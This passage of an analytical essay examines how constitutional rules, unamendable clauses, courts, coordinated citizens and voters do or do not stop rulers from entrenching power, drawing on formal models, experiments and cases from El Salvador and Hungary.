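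Most constitutions use one rule for ordinary business and a harder one for amendments. Barbera and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary business is self-stable in every society if changing it requires unanimity. A two-thirds requirement is not always enough. In one of their examples, 11 of 16 voters, just over two thirds, want a threshold below simple majority for ordinary decisions. But requiring unanimity in a country of millions would block every amendment, including good ones.

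### Rules that survive any belief

In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) asks which rules would survive no matter what people came to believe about future votes. The paper mainly applies to online organisations that members govern through voting software. Gafni allows rules that give some people more votes than others, or none, so a majority can vote to take away a minority's power.

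Every rule that gives each person a fixed number of votes survives under some belief that everyone shares. Very few survive under all such beliefs, even if indifferent people always vote to keep the existing rule. Those few are dictatorship, majority rule among three people with everyone else excluded, and rules under which one person has a veto but needs the support of someone on a specified list. Majority rule among more than three people does not survive under every shared belief.

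A small example built from Gafni's definitions shows how a false belief could lead a majority to end majority rule. Five people, A to E, decide by majority. Someone convinces them that on every coming question, D and E will side with one of A, B and C, chosen at random, against the other two. A, B and C then each expect to lose two votes out of three. If D and E had no vote, each of the three would expect to win two out of three. The three are a majority, so they vote to exclude D and E, even if none of them dislikes majority rule in principle.

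A threshold above two thirds can lose all its support if people come to believe that each future proposal will please two thirds of the public, with a different third losing each time. Suppose passing a tax requires 75 percent. Every such proposal would fail, so each person expects to get the result he wants only a third of the time. Under simple majority, he would expect to get it two thirds of the time. Everyone therefore votes to lower the threshold, and no amendment rule can prevent the change because the vote is unanimous.

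These results concern the worst belief a public could hold. They don't measure how hard it would be to make people hold it. It would be difficult to persuade a country that every tax will please two thirds of the public if past taxes had not. Gafni also finds that people who look further ahead can keep better rules. In computer searches of groups of four and five, some rules survived only because members foresaw that the tempting replacement would lead to something worse.

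Like Barbera and Jackson, Gafni finds that requiring unanimity for rule changes can protect majority rule. But Gafni doubts that making rules harder to change helps much in practice, because whoever controls ordinary decisions also controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and can use them to make the stricter requirement ineffective.

### Unamendable clauses and the courts that enforce them

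Some constitutions try to put certain clauses beyond any majority's reach. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. A ruler might try to repeal this ban first and then the clauses it protects, but German lawyers generally interpret the constitution as forbidding repeal of the ban too.

An unamendable clause still needs someone to enforce it. Honduras's 1982 constitution barred presidents from re-election and made the bar unamendable. In 2015 Supreme Court judges set it aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017. No majority, manufactured or sincere, had to vote for an amendment. A ruler facing such a clause needs only to persuade or choose a few judges.

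Courts sometimes stop popular presidents. In February 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court voted 7 to 2 to block a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe seek a third consecutive term. Uribe was very popular and might well have won, but he accepted the ruling and left office. The court had no army, so its success depended on Uribe's willingness to obey, or on his expectation that others would not support him if he refused.

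### Citizens who expect one another to resist

Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that limits on government last only if officials have an interest in respecting them. Citizens can give officials that interest by resisting violations together, but they face a coordination problem because few people want to resist alone.

Suppose a ruler plans to take away a right that farmers and miners each value at 4. Each group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance works only if both groups resist. The farmers expect to gain from resisting only if they think the miners are more than 25 percent likely to join them, and the same is true for the miners. If each group puts the chance at 50 percent, both resist and the ruler backs down. If propaganda lowers each group's estimate to 20 percent, neither resists, although both value the right as much as before.

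This kind of persuasion may be easier than changing what people want. Most people know what they think about a right, but they have to guess what millions of strangers think, and a swarm of fake accounts can distort that guess. A ruler can also target one group at a time and offer the other a share of the proceeds. Weingast emphasises that such differing interests make it hard for citizens to coordinate by themselves.

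A written constitution helps by giving people the same signal to act on. PolicyEd's plain-language account of this idea describes clear lines that citizens can see a government cross. Dragu and Polborn (2021) apply similar reasoning to the officials who carry out a ruler's orders. A police officer who refuses an illegal order alone may lose his job, but if most officers refuse, the order fails. Publicising human rights laws can help, because each officer then knows the law and knows that the others know it.

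A ruler can weaken this signal by disputing what the constitution means. *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics* (Calvert and Johnson, 1998) treats interpretation as part of the coordination problem. If the ruler's lawyers offer a plausible reading under which a third term is legal, a citizen who rejects it may still wonder how many others accept it. Enough doubt may keep people at home even if the ruler doesn't win the legal argument.

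Agreements of this kind often break down. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 have a half-life of only sixteen years. If the risk were constant, about 4 percent of surviving constitutions would fail each year.

### How few voters punish their own side

Citizens can also defend the rules at the ballot box, without risking arrest, by voting against politicians who break them. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested whether Americans would. In 2018 they asked 1,691 people to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature. Each candidate had a randomly assigned party, policies and personal background. Some also took an undemocratic position, such as supporting the closure of polling stations in areas that supported the other party or saying the governor should ignore certain court rulings.

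Taking such a position cut a candidate's average vote share from 50 to 38.3 percent. But random assignment produced many pairs that would be unusual in a real election, such as two candidates with the same policies. Among pairs with realistic combinations of party and policy, the loss was only 3.5 percentage points. In a two-candidate race, that would defeat only a candidate who would otherwise have won with less than 53.5 percent.

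Party loyalty explains much of this leniency. When both candidates respected democratic rules, 63.1 percent of people chose their own party's candidate over the other party's. That fell to 54.8 percent when their own party's candidate took an undemocratic position, so only about 13 percent of those supporters switched. Democrats and Republicans were about equally forgiving of their own side. Most people had correctly identified the positions as undemocratic in an earlier survey, so ignorance was not the reason. They cared about democracy, but less than about tax, immigration or party.

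A real election in Montana gave similar results. The night before a special election for Congress in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast the next day. Voters crossed party lines to punish Gianforte only in politically moderate precincts, and he won by 50.2 percent to 44.1.

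A ruler can win over voters like these without turning them against democratic rules, just by making something else seem more important. In the experiment, people punished undemocratic candidates less when the two candidates' policies were further apart, so a ruler gains by convincing supporters that the other side's policies would be a disaster. The evenly split public that Kunievsky predicts would be less useful to such a ruler, because in a close election even a loss of 3.5 points can decide the result.

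### Giving up checks to end gridlock

Thresholds, delays and panels work by blocking things, which gives a ruler a reason to call for their removal. *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* (Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra, 2023) used a laboratory experiment in Uruguay to study how people react to such blocking. The 243 participants repeatedly chose between two rules. Under checks and balances, a reform passed only if the executive and the legislature both proposed it. Under special powers, the executive decided alone, but each participant paid a cost that represented corruption.

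When the legislature was not blocking a reform, participants chose special powers 10.2 percent of the time. They chose them more often in all four kinds of gridlock:

| What participants knew about the blocked reform | Rise in choice of special powers |
|---|---|
| An unbiased executive wanted it, so it was good | 49 points |
| It had a 90 percent chance of being good | 31 points |
| It had a 20 percent chance of being good | 19 points |
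| An unbiased legislature opposed it, so it was bad | 10 points |

The first two reactions make sense if the reform's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The last two are mistakes. In most sessions, a participant who chose special powers in the last situation lost 104 points, 80 from the bad policy and 24 from the corruption. The 19-point result is less certain than the others because it is no longer statistically significant after corrections for testing several hypotheses and for similarities between people in the same session.

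Nobody in the laboratory argued for special powers. The researchers only asked participants, before each choice, whether there was gridlock. Most participants saw neutral labels, and political wording did not clearly change how participants reacted. A real president seeking special powers would also blame the opposition and promise results. When Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in 1992, 71 percent of Peruvians supported the closure in a poll that Forteza and colleagues cite.

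If a citizens' panel blocked a manufactured majority, the ruler could likewise use people's frustration to campaign against the panel. The protection may then last only until the panel's first important decision.

### El Salvador's second vote

Under El Salvador's 1983 constitution, one Legislative Assembly could approve an amendment by simple majority, but the next assembly had to ratify it by a two-thirds vote. No assembly could amend the articles on alternation in the presidency.

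President Nayib Bukele's party, New Ideas, gained control of the courts before it changed these rules. On 1 May 2021, the first day of a new assembly, 64 of the 84 deputies voted to dismiss all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In September, their replacements ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term. On 4 February 2024, he won that term with about 85 percent of the vote, and his party took 54 of the 60 seats in a smaller assembly.

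The outgoing assembly then approved a change to the amendment rule on 29 April 2024, two days before its term ended. Voters had already elected the new assembly, so they had no chance to judge the change at the polls before that assembly ratified it on 29 January 2025, by 57 votes to 3. From then on, three quarters of the deputies could amend the constitution without waiting for the next assembly to ratify the change.

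The assembly used the new power on 31 July 2025, voting 57 to 3 to remove the limit on presidential terms, lengthen each term from five years to six and abolish the second round of presidential elections. Under the old rule, these changes would have had to wait for an assembly elected in 2027. The new rule raised the required majority from two thirds to three quarters, but New Ideas and its allies held 95 percent of the seats, so only the delay had constrained them.

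Much of Bukele's popularity seems sincere. El Salvador once had one of the highest murder rates in the world, but after mass arrests under emergency powers, the official rate had fallen to about 2 per 100,000 people by 2024. Critics dispute the official count, but people can see whether gangs still control their street. As Lippmann argued, people are hard to mislead about results they experience directly. But people may hesitate to criticise a government with such powers of arrest, so polls may overstate its support.

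Approval of Bukele's record on crime is also different from approval of unlimited terms. El Salvador held no referendum on the amendments. Bukele's supporters would probably have kept approving of him if he had kept the term limit, and most kept approving when he removed it. If so, public approval did not determine his choice, and his existing support was enough for him to escape the constraint that approval is supposed to impose, without manufacturing support for the change itself.

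### Hungary's two-thirds majority

Hungary's old constitution allowed two thirds of the members of parliament to amend it. A clause added in 1995 required four fifths to agree on the procedure for drafting a new one, but two thirds could repeal that clause. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz and its ally won about 53 percent of the party-list vote and 68 percent of the seats. They were well short of four fifths, so in July they used their two-thirds majority to delete the requirement. Parliament passed a new constitution without a referendum on 18 April 2011, by 262 votes to 44 with one abstention. Much of the opposition boycotted the vote.

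The governing majority also weakened the Constitutional Court, which might have stopped it. It restricted the court's power to review budget and tax laws and increased the number of judges from 11 to 15. An amendment in March 2013 then barred the court from judging the content of constitutional amendments, so it could check only whether parliament had followed the correct procedure.

Mass persuasion explains little of the majority that Fidesz won in 2010. Many voters were angry with a Socialist government that had presided over a scandal and an economic crisis, and the electoral system gave Fidesz a much larger share of seats than of votes. Fidesz had not campaigned on replacing the constitution, so the vote is poor evidence that the public wanted a new one. By the later elections, the party had redrawn the electoral map and its allies controlled much of the media. It is harder to say how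 much of its support in those years it had manufactured.

Even with that advantage, Fidesz lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party on 12 April 2026. The government dominated the media, and its campaign included AI-generated videos attacking Magyar. Orbán conceded, ending 16 years in power. The defeat suggests that living standards and corruption, which voters could judge for themselves, eventually outweighed what the government told them. It is weaker evidence about what AI could do for a ruler, since most of the government's campaign used older methods such as broadcasting, billboards and social media posts.

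Tisza won a little over half of the party-list vote and more than two thirds of the 199 seats. The size of the victory mattered because Fidesz had put many policies into laws that only two thirds of parliament could change, and had filled offices with people whose terms outlasted its own. A government with 55 percent of the seats could have replaced the ministers but could not have changed those laws. Tisza has the votes to change them, and to introduce the two-term limit on prime ministers that Magyar promised.

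The old electoral system helped Fidesz win the majority that wrote the constitution. Fidesz replaced that system in 2011, but the new one also favours the largest party, and it has now given Fidesz's opponent, Tisza, the power to rewrite the constitution. If Tisza adopts a term limit with a two-thirds majority, a later party with two thirds of the seats can remove it, regardless of what persuaded people to vote for that party.
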